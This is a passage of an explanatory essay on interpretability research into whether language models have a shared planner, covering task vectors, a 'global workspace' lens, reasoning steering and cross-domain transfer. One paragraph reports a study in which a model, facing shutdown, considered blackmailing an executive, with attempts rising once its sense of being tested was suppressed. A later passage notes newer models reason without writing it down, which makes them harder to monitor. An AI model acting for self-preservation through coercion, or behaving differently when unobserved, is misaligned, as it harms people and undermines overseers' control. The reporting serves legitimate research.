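| Language of a country | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency of a country | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
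| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Neither method of choosing heads is consistently better, and the two sets of ten heads share only two or three. For antonyms, both sets work well, although one is in layers 12 to 15 and the other mostly in layers 6 to 9. So finding one place where the task can be changed doesn't rule out others. In GPT-J, the two methods agree on more heads and work equally well.

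Extraction also misses much of what a vector can do. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained a vector $\theta$ directly, adjusting it to minimise

$$-\log p(y\mid x,\theta),$$

where $y$ is the right answer to query $x$. When they added these learned vectors to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on seven datasets was 83.5%. Function vectors gave 37.3%, a version of Hendel and colleagues' method gave 37.8%, and eight examples in the prompt gave just under 80%. Learned vectors even worked at the fourth token of the prompt, where the extracted ones almost always failed.

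These results show how strongly a single vector can influence the model, but they are weaker evidence of how it normally represents a task, because training may find a direction that the model never uses on its own. Training also requires correct answers for the new task, which developers might not have for a goal the model has never pursued.

The learned vectors also don't transfer well. Yang and colleagues trained one on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on six other datasets. It got 46% on a similar dataset with the same two labels, about what guessing would give, and at most 1.3% on the other five. It seems to have carried over the labels but not the ability to choose between them.

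### Combining tasks

Todd and colleagues tested whether they could make a vector for a new task by adding and subtracting vectors for simpler ones. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first country, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. They combined these to name the capital of the last country, Paris:

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

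With the resulting vector, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 15% using a vector extracted from examples of the full task and 32% when given ten such examples. This suggests that the model represents the choice of an item separately from what it does with that item. But the same approach produced the right answer only 7% of the time when the task was to give the antonym of the last word, and 6% when it was to give the word's French translation.

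Learned vectors can also be added together. The sum of a vector for translating into French and one for changing masculine words to feminine could turn "actor" into *actrice*. The sum did much better on such words than examples of the combined task did.

### Tasks that one vector can't hold

Some tasks are simple to state but hard to put into one vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single worked example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, an example with input $x_v$ and output $y_v$ gives the mapping

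$$W=y_v x_v^{\top}.$$

This turns every input $x$ into a multiple of $y_v$, because $Wx=y_v(x_v\cdot x)$.

Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, so the same mapping must turn "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both letters are outputs, so both must be multiples of $y_v$, and therefore of each other. If $A=ca$, then $c^2=1$, because applying the mapping twice must return the original letter. So the mapping can only leave a letter's representation unchanged or reverse its sign.

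Real language models are more complicated, but Llama-7B failed as this theory predicts. With task vectors, it changed letters to upper case with 91% accuracy and to lower case with 99%. When it had to switch each letter to the opposite case, its accuracy was only 55%, compared with 100% when it was given examples. It could produce the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. Antonyms also work in both directions, but accuracy with the task vector was still 73%, perhaps because the model represents opposites as something like $x$ and $-x$.

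Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found another limit when they tested both kinds of extracted vector on two negation tasks. In "I do not call customer service often", the first task is to find the word "not", and the second is to find the words it applies to. The test sentences were ones that the models handled correctly when given examples. At the best layers, the vectors let GPT-J find the negation about 90% of the time and Qwen3-4B about 80%, but accuracy on the second task was between 0% and 50%.

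*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successfully formed only if it does nearly as well as a prompt with examples and better than a prompt without them. The vectors for the second negation task generally don't meet this criterion, which may be partly because the answer is several words long.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain one reason why a fixed vector loses information. Let $u'$ be what an attention head would output if the examples were hidden. With the examples visible, its output is exactly

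$$u=wu'+b,$$

where $w$ is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what it copies from the examples. If the head gives 60% of its attention to the examples, $w$ is 0.4. A fixed vector can stand in for $b$, but it can't scale down $u'$, which depends on the current query.

Xiong and colleagues therefore store average values of $w$ and $b$ for every head, at every layer and kind of position, and apply them when the model runs without examples. On eight tasks, including multi-step maths problems, this did better overall than function vectors and task vectors. Only a few places mattered most, but they differed between tasks.

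### Representations that last for one step

A long-range goal has to keep influencing the model while it does other things. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how long task representations last in three Gemma 3 models. The prompts alternated between questions marked "Q:" and answers marked "A:". A probe could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from the activity at almost any of these marks. But copying activity into a prompt without examples usually restored the task only if the activity came from the colon just before the answer.

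The task is therefore readable nearly everywhere, but it takes a transferable form only when the model is about to use it. For two counting tasks, even the activity at that colon restored less than half the accuracy the models had with 32 examples.

Li and colleagues also tried tasks with longer answers. The vector's influence lasted in some tasks, including some that applied one operation to a whole list, but faded in others as the model wrote. When the answer combined different subtasks, such as an antonym followed by something unrelated, the vector mostly restored only the first. Representations of the later subtasks formed at the commas before their answers. Changing only the representations at the commas didn't fully restore those subtasks, so the information seems to be spread over several tokens.

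In these mixed tasks, the easiest representation to find and copy was the one for the next small step. An experimenter who overwrote it might change one subtask without changing the overall aim, whereas Wentworth proposes changing only the target of the outermost search.

### Selecting a task and setting a goal

Researchers can use function vectors to change what a model does by changing its internal activity, without changing the request. The experiment with conflicting examples shows this particularly clearly, because the model followed the vector rather than the examples in its prompt. This result is good evidence that a model can represent a task separately from the query and the answer.

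These vectors mostly select a mapping that the model already performs. In their main tests, Todd and colleagues used only queries that the model could answer when given examples. In the navigation program, adding a function vector would be like switching from "directions" to "nearby restaurants". Even if the switch worked perfectly, it wouldn't show whether the directions come from a route-finder or from memorised routes.

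A function vector changes which procedure the model applies to the same input, whereas giving a retargetable planner a new goal would leave its procedure unchanged. The failures with two-way mappings and negation therefore aren't strong evidence against a retargetable planner. Researchers might only have to specify the new goal, and the planner would compute how to reach it.

One experiment with learned vectors comes a little closer to changing a model's goal. Yang and colleagues trained a vector to make a model favour short-term rewards over long-term ones when answering questions. Another language model rated the answers as more short-sighted than those produced with extracted vectors or with examples. But each question offered two choices, one of them short-sighted, so the model only had to pick one and explain it, not find a way to get the reward.

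A better test would use a task that takes many steps. For example, a model could be running a small online shop with instructions to reduce shipping costs. Researchers would find its internal representation of that goal and replace it with one for faster delivery, without changing the instructions. They should build the replacement from the model's general concept of fast delivery, because one built from examples of the model speeding up deliveries might carry over a familiar routine along with the goal.

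If the vector gave the model a new goal, the model should start choosing different steps, such as looking up delivery times before anything in the prompt mentions them. If the vector only made the model talk about speed, the model might mention speed in its messages to customers but keep choosing the cheapest courier.

The researchers could then add an obstacle, such as the fastest courier no longer serving one region. A model that was planning for speed would look for another fast option there, or perhaps move some stock closer. They should compare its results with the same model's results when it is explicitly told to make deliveries faster, since a partly successful change could still leave it performing far below its ability.

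Finally, researchers should stop intervening and see whether the model keeps pursuing the new goal. When Todd and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, they added their vectors again at every new token, so those results don't show whether the model would have stayed on the task without further intervention. In the shop, the model should still be comparing couriers by speed fifty steps later. It might do so only because it wrote "aim for faster delivery" in its notes and kept rereading it, so the researchers would also need to test the model with such notes removed.

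## Reasoning machinery shared across subjects in large models

In the online shop, a goal such as faster delivery would have to affect many steps. This would be easier if the model kept a few important concepts in a common format that all its processes could use. Anthropic found something like this in its Claude models and announced it in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes exchange information through a shared workspace.

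### Finding the workspace

The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for words that a model could say later, whether or not it is about to say them. The logit lens does this poorly in early layers because it reads every layer as if it represented words in the same way as the final layer. The researchers therefore built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how a small change at one layer affects what the model writes afterwards.

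If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, a small change to it also changes the final layer's stream at that token and at every later token $t'$. The researchers calculated these effects on 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Multiplying the stream by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activity generally makes the model more likely to write. Without the averaging, the lens would also pick up effects that occur only in one prompt.

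Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector, and only about 25 of these are noticeably active at once. The J-space is the set of activity patterns that adding a few of these vectors in positive amounts can produce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The lens gives meaningful results from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Results from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly show the next word.

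In between, the lens often shows the steps of a calculation. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

### Replacing a concept

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider without writing the word. The researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" by exchanging the strengths of their two vectors. With the vectors as the columns of $V$, the strengths are $c=V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and the new activity is

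$$h'=h+V(\sigma(c)-c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" has 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and everything else stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered 6 instead of 8.

On 50 questions like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer, "8".

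Another control started from representations of the intermediate concepts that the researchers had obtained without the J-lens. They split each one into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value, the remainder worked only 6% of the time. (The lens selects directions by their effect on output, so some advantage for the J-space is unsurprising.)

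The same concept can also serve several operations. For prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the researchers made the same swap, replacing France with China, and the model gave the right answer for China every time. Across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, these swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space.

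The experiment closest to planning involved a series of choices between A and B, ending with A. The prompt stated whether the latest result had made the model happy or sad, and instructed the model to consider repeating or switching its choice. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these representations in the J-space reversed the model's choice. The J-space therefore held a strategy that affected the next action, much as it held planned rhymes in couplets. But the prompt had named both strategies, so the model only had to select one.

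### Tasks that bypass the workspace

A model can use information without using the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and passages with fixed-width lines, then gave it different tasks. In the examples below, they replaced Spanish with French, or line lengths in the forties with ones in the sixties.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
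| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| State the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | F | S |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | Breaks at about the right width | No change |

The results were similar across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. When the model only had to break lines, numbers almost never appeared in the J-space, although the model must have been counting. The countdown machinery described earlier can apparently work without the workspace, and a well-practised planning routine might too.

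The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was likely to write next, to disrupt its reasoning more than its ability to say the answer. The removal hardly affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a text. But Sonnet 4.5 fell well below an unaltered Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and multi-step questions. On maths problems, the removal did much less damage when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly.

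### One planner or a common channel?

These experiments test whether different processes can exchange content through a common channel, not whether one planning process works across domains. The navigation program could have a display that shows the current destination to all its parts. Changing the display from "airport" to "station" would redirect the drivers in both Lisbon and Osaka, even if each city had its own route-finder. Breaking the display would disrupt navigation in both cities too, so the losses on many tasks after the researchers removed J-space content aren't evidence of a shared planner.

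The evidence for the channel itself is good. The next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Certain attention heads also seem to specialise in carrying J-space content between tokens. In one experiment, researchers inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an inserted thought. Disabling the top 1% of these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers caused no reduction.

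A common channel could make Wentworth's proposal easier, because several planners might get a new target from it. But the J-lens gives only a list of words. If it shows "station", "bridge" and "airport", researchers can't tell which is the destination, which is an obstacle and which is a place to pass through. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the lens misses how concepts fit together and works poorly for concepts without a single-token name.

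The J-space also has limited capacity. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest in their invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that the roughly 25 concepts active in the J-space may be facets of a single "state of mind". A plan with many subgoals probably wouldn't fit at one token, although the model can use attention to retrieve parts of it from earlier tokens.

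Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He finds the evidence for a shared working memory compelling, but says the J-lens shows which variables a model stores and reveals little about the algorithms that compute them.

Nanda is less convinced by an experiment on a longer decision. Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed vectors for words suggesting a test, attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that removing these vectors may only stop the model from writing that it is being tested, which would affect everything it writes next.

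Nanda and his colleagues also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weight model. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts, but not on poetry or arithmetic. On questions with an unspoken intermediate fact, swapping the final answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate facts, so those results don't show that the model reasons in steps. Nanda thinks the failures may have occurred because the replication had mistakes or because Qwen is less capable.

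Their most interesting result for shared machinery involved Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" These appeared in Qwen's J-space on many kinds of ambiguous text, including poems, quotations and crossword clues. Steering against them made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or keep a poem rhyming. The tokens may signal that the model is starting a subroutine for resolving ambiguity, which would be a clue to how it chooses subroutines. This is preliminary, because the researchers picked the prompts by hand and removing the vectors without steering against them had little effect.

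### Backtracking, checking and when to do them

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, often use the same few techniques on different problems. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared five such models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and more often expressed uncertainty, tested examples or backtracked (dropped one approach and tried another). The study looked for steering vectors for these behaviours but not for deduction, because every language model does that.

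A general planner would need a way to drop a failing approach, so a single backtracking mechanism for all subjects would be an important part of one. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a base model, one without the extra reasoning training, already contains a direction related to backtracking. Adding a vector computed from the base model's activity to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as effectively as adding one computed from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

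The two models therefore seem to share a representation that only the reasoning model uses to start backtracking. The researchers suggest that it may stand for something more abstract. But they measured success by the proportion of words associated with backtracking, and a model could write such words without changing its approach.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether training teaches a model these skills or only when to use them. To find out, they built hybrids of a base model and its reasoning version:

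1. They averaged the reasoning model's activity over each sentence it wrote and sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.
3. They let the base model write an answer. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

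The researchers then measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid made up:

$$R=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning}-\text{base}}.$$

If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, then $R$ is 0.75.

Despite the title, Venhoff and colleagues conclude in the version published in 2026 that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while training it to imitate another model's written reasoning gives it new ones. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the difference on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with vectors added at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. They recovered just 11% for four models trained by imitation, and about 20% for QwQ-32B, which was trained in both ways.

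The first half of that conclusion has better support. A handful of vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have supplied most of the skill. But the low figure for imitation could also mean that single vectors are too crude to reproduce what those models learned. The categories seem stable, at least in one 7B model, where about 93% of them matched across sorting runs with different random starting points.

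A single mechanism that decided when to check, backtrack or set a subgoal in every subject would be a strong candidate for a general planner. The hybrids can't show that one exists, because they ran the full reasoning model alongside the base model to decide when to intervene, and that model could decide differently for geometry and for algebra. The researchers measured the hybrids' accuracy only on maths. They evaluated the categories on questions from many subjects, but two steps can both count as "checking" and still depend on different circuits.

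A direct test would take a backtracking vector from algebra and add it to the model's activations while it works on a legal question. If the machinery is shared, the model should drop its current argument and find a better one. Researchers would also need to remove that direction and see whether the model stopped backtracking in both subjects, because steering alone can't show that the model normally uses the same direction for each. Higher scores in law after training on maths wouldn't be enough evidence, since they don't show which mechanism the model uses.

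### Reasoning that the newest models don't write down

All of this evidence comes from models now well behind the strongest ones. The hybrids used models with at most 32 billion weights, and most of the workspace experiments used Claude models from the 4.5 generation. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has extra safeguards for general release. During testing, these models solved two open problems in black-hole physics.

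Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Failures to find planning in small models are therefore weak evidence about what the newest models do. Small models may lack long hidden plans partly because they can't do enough computation without writing down intermediate results, and Mythos 5.2 evidently can do more. Like rhyme planning at the line break in Gemma-3, other kinds of planning may appear only in models larger than those that researchers have studied in this detail.

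But a model that reasons more without writing may just be able to run separate circuits for more steps, so this ability doesn't necessarily mean it has a shared planner.

Repeating the removal experiment on Mythos 5.2 would help show how it solves problems without writing out its reasoning. If it depends on the workspace, removing J-space content should make it much worse at those problems, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 when answering maths questions directly. If the removal has little effect, that reasoning may have become automatic, and the J-lens would probably miss much of it.

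## What behaviour across domains shows

Researchers outside the AI companies can't inspect the internals of models like Claude Fable 5.2, but they can give the models new tasks and watch what they do. Current agents accept almost any task that someone can put into words. Changing the prompt is enough to retarget their behaviour, so the same model will write a program, plan a trip or dispute a bill.

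This is true even of tasks far from ordinary text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis connected language models to a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and moving a chess piece to give checkmate. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

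One general planner could produce this flexibility, but so could a large store of narrow methods, if the prompt triggers the right one. Adding more tasks to the list doesn't show which explanation is right, because the store may be very large and a few methods, such as "walk to the object and pick it up", cover many requests.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when the usual cues are missing or misleading, and when a model gets better at one kind of task.

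### Familiar problems under unfamiliar names

Classical planning problems are written in a formal language that lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes, so researchers can rename everything in a problem without changing its solution. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed terms such as "clear" and "on-table" in Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks. A language model found valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with the original names, but only 40.0% with every term renamed. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible after the renaming.

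Stronger models do much better when the names are changed. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports a similar test on problems from a planning competition. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not recognise under their new names, it lost only 4, 1, 1 and 1 of the tasks it had solved under the original names. The older GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none.

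Gemini's result is hard to explain if the model finds its methods by recognising names. It also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed problems, so it may have worked through a general procedure in text. But these problems all have the same formal layout, and a method that works on all of them may not help in a negotiation.

The drop in Debnath and colleagues' test isn't good evidence against a shared planner. A shared planner that used local heuristics would also do worse after renaming, because it would no longer be obvious that a rule of thumb about stacked blocks applies.

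### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a test with a misleading cue for GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose moves on a grid did not change when researchers patched its activity. The paper reports that the model did about equally well when its grids were rotated or mirrored. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

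The researchers then took away the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. A planner that judged moves only by whether they led to the goal would ignore a useless key, so the model seems to have a habit of going for keys. The habit was weak, though, since about 97% of the model's moves were optimal and nearly every run reached the goal.

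### Does practice at maths improve planning?

If a model uses one planner for many subjects, improving that planner in one subject should help in the others. Several groups have trained models on maths with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, then tested them on unrelated tasks.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base this way. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding benchmark and from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions. On ACPBench, a set of questions about planning, it rose from 10.7% to 65.4%.

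The 55-point rise in planning reported by Huan and colleagues is weaker evidence for a shared planner than it looks, because the starting score is doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model and got 54.3% on ACPBench before any extra training. Much of the rise may therefore come from how Huan and colleagues ran the test, such as how they prompted the model or read its answers.

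The doubtful score also affects their summary measure, the Transferability Index:

$$TI=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on maths}}.$$

The trained model scored 79.6 on four other reasoning benchmarks. ACPBench accounts for about 87% of the gain in the numerator because the score on it rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of over 500%.

Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy of Qwen on those problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The table gives their scores as percentages.

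| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B before | After maths | After maths and code | Gemma-3-12B before | After maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Tool use (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

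Maths training improved planning in Qwen and made it slightly worse in Gemma. Gemma also improved little at maths, so it had less to transfer. Qwen's planning scores may have risen because the base model learned to give its answers in a usable form, not because it got better at planning. Its score on CoQA, which asks questions in conversation, also rose from 11.8% to 53.6% after maths training, and better planning is an unlikely reason for that.

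*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 maths problems or 100 coding problems. On a different set of 3,100 reasoning problems, the original model scored 56.0%, and the copies scored 63.5% after games, 62.3% after maths and 59.0% after code. All three kinds of training helped, so some of the improvement may have little to do with whether a copy trained on games, maths or code. Results on harder maths and software engineering tests were inconclusive.

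In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model improved by 21.8% on algebra after training on games, although its progress on the games soon stalled. If the training had improved a planner that the model uses for both, its performance on the games should have improved too.

Results on transfer to puzzles vary a lot. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07% to as much as 24.08% but made its coding worse. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that maths training barely helped with code or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. According to *When Domains Interact* (2026), training in any of four domains helped Qwen3-4B-Base with maths, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with training in those domains.

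*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar asymmetry and suggests that it arises because maths, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from. Later training can therefore bring out more existing knowledge in these subjects than in logic or simulation. Uneven transfer is thus compatible with a shared planner.

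### Choosing better without planning better

Cheng and colleagues explain how maths training could raise a planning score without improving any planning ability. In their simplified model, a network first chooses a strategy $z$ from a library and then carries it out. Training on a maths problem $x$ changes how often it chooses each strategy, and this affects its choices on another problem $x'$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x')\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid x)}\right]^{c}.$$

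Here $\pi$ is the probability of choosing a strategy, and $c$ measures how much the network's representations of the two problems overlap.

Suppose a model checks every case 20% of the time and guesses 80% of the time, on both maths and planning problems. Training on maths reverses these proportions for maths problems, so checking becomes four times as likely and guessing a quarter as likely. If $c=0.5$, the factors for planning are the square roots of these, 2 and 0.5. The weights become 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the model checks every case half the time on planning problems. On a planning problem that checking always solves and guessing never does, its score rises from 20% to 50%. On one that only guessing solves, its score falls from 80% to 50%.

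Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used on 240 questions before and after maths training, with 16 answers per question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers, though the original model might have used it in a larger sample.

This fits the finding from the hybrid models that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. It doesn't show that one library serves every subject, because Cheng and colleagues make that assumption to do the analysis.

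### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal. Their score is

$$G=\frac{R-R_0}{R^*-R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*$ is what the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. The researchers estimated $R^*$ by testing the model on each part of the task separately.

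One task was to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly wrong heights. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, and the model measures well enough that it could average 18 cm. If its towers average only 17 cm, $G$ is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measured badly but made full use of its measurements would score 1.

The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disruptions, and to do all this without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

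The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would keep rebuilding a fallen tower. A single mechanism that controls how persistently a model pursues any goal could explain this. But a model that had learned to keep its answers short might also stop measuring early in every task, whether or not it had a shared planner.

The tasks were also very similar, since they all involved stacking blocks and shared several parts. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across tens of domains. They ran their tests in March and April 2025 and had to leave out reasoning models because these models often made up the environment's replies.

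### Uneven ability

In the robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, but no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. A model could know what to do with a sock and still be unable to grip it, so the laundry failure doesn't establish that models rely on a separate skill for each task.

Earlier robot tests by Anthropic support this distinction. Models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Similarly, a good project manager who knew no surgery would plan a heart operation poorly. Similar performance across tasks wouldn't prove that a model has a shared planner either, since training could have supplied a separate good method for each task.

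### Matching knowledge before testing transfer

Researchers could separate planning from knowledge by teaching a model to plan in one domain, then testing it in another where they have made sure it knows the relevant facts. The closest existing experiment is in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* by Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen-3-1.7B on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. The model then produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two others. Further training that rewarded valid plans didn't help.

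Each prompt stated the new domain's rules in full, so the model had all the information it needed. But the researchers didn't check whether it could apply those rules one step at a time. A model that misread the rules would fail even if it had a good planner. The model was also very small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that larger models may behave differently.

A fuller experiment could use two invented domains, such as a pottery studio with one shared kiln and a ferry company with unusual fuel rules:

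1. Teach several copies of a model the rules of both domains, until they answer single-step questions equally well. One question might be whether a ferry can leave port with half a tank.
2. Train one copy to make long plans for the studio.
3. Give a control copy the same amount of training on single-step studio questions, with answers of similar length and format.
4. Train a third copy to make long plans for the ferries.
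5. Check that all three still know the ferry rules equally well, then test them on long ferry problems.

The share of the possible improvement that transfers is

$$T=\frac{\text{studio planner}-\text{control}}{\text{ferry planner}-\text{control}}.$$

If the control copy solves 30% of the ferry problems, the studio planner 45% and the ferry planner 60%, $T$ is 0.5. The control copy has practised the same answer format, so learning to give usable answers can't explain the studio planner's advantage over it. That advantage should also be larger on problems that need more steps. If it is just as large on very short problems, the studio planner has probably learned something other than planning.

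The researchers should repeat this with several pairs of domains, because kiln and ferry scheduling may need the same subroutine. A $T$ near zero would not rule out a shared planner, since the training might have taught only heuristics for kilns. A high $T$ could come from a useful habit in the written reasoning, such as listing the constraints first, so they should also test the copies without written reasoning. If the advantage remained, they could disable the parts of the network that the studio training changed and see whether the advantage on ferries disappeared.

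## What shared planning machinery would imply for an agency threshold

If practice at scheduling a pottery kiln made a model better at scheduling ferries, designing experiments and running a company, all these abilities could improve together. Some alignment researchers expect this to happen at an agency threshold, a level of capability at which a system rather suddenly begins to pursue goals coherently across domains.

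### One mechanism for every domain

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with no degrees in between. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Even a very simple machine can have this property, but one that falls just short of it is fundamentally more limited.

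Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator". In an unfamiliar environment, it quickly works out how to do well, without much trial and error. For example, someone who hears the rules of a new game can think of sensible moves before playing it. The argument for a threshold has three steps:

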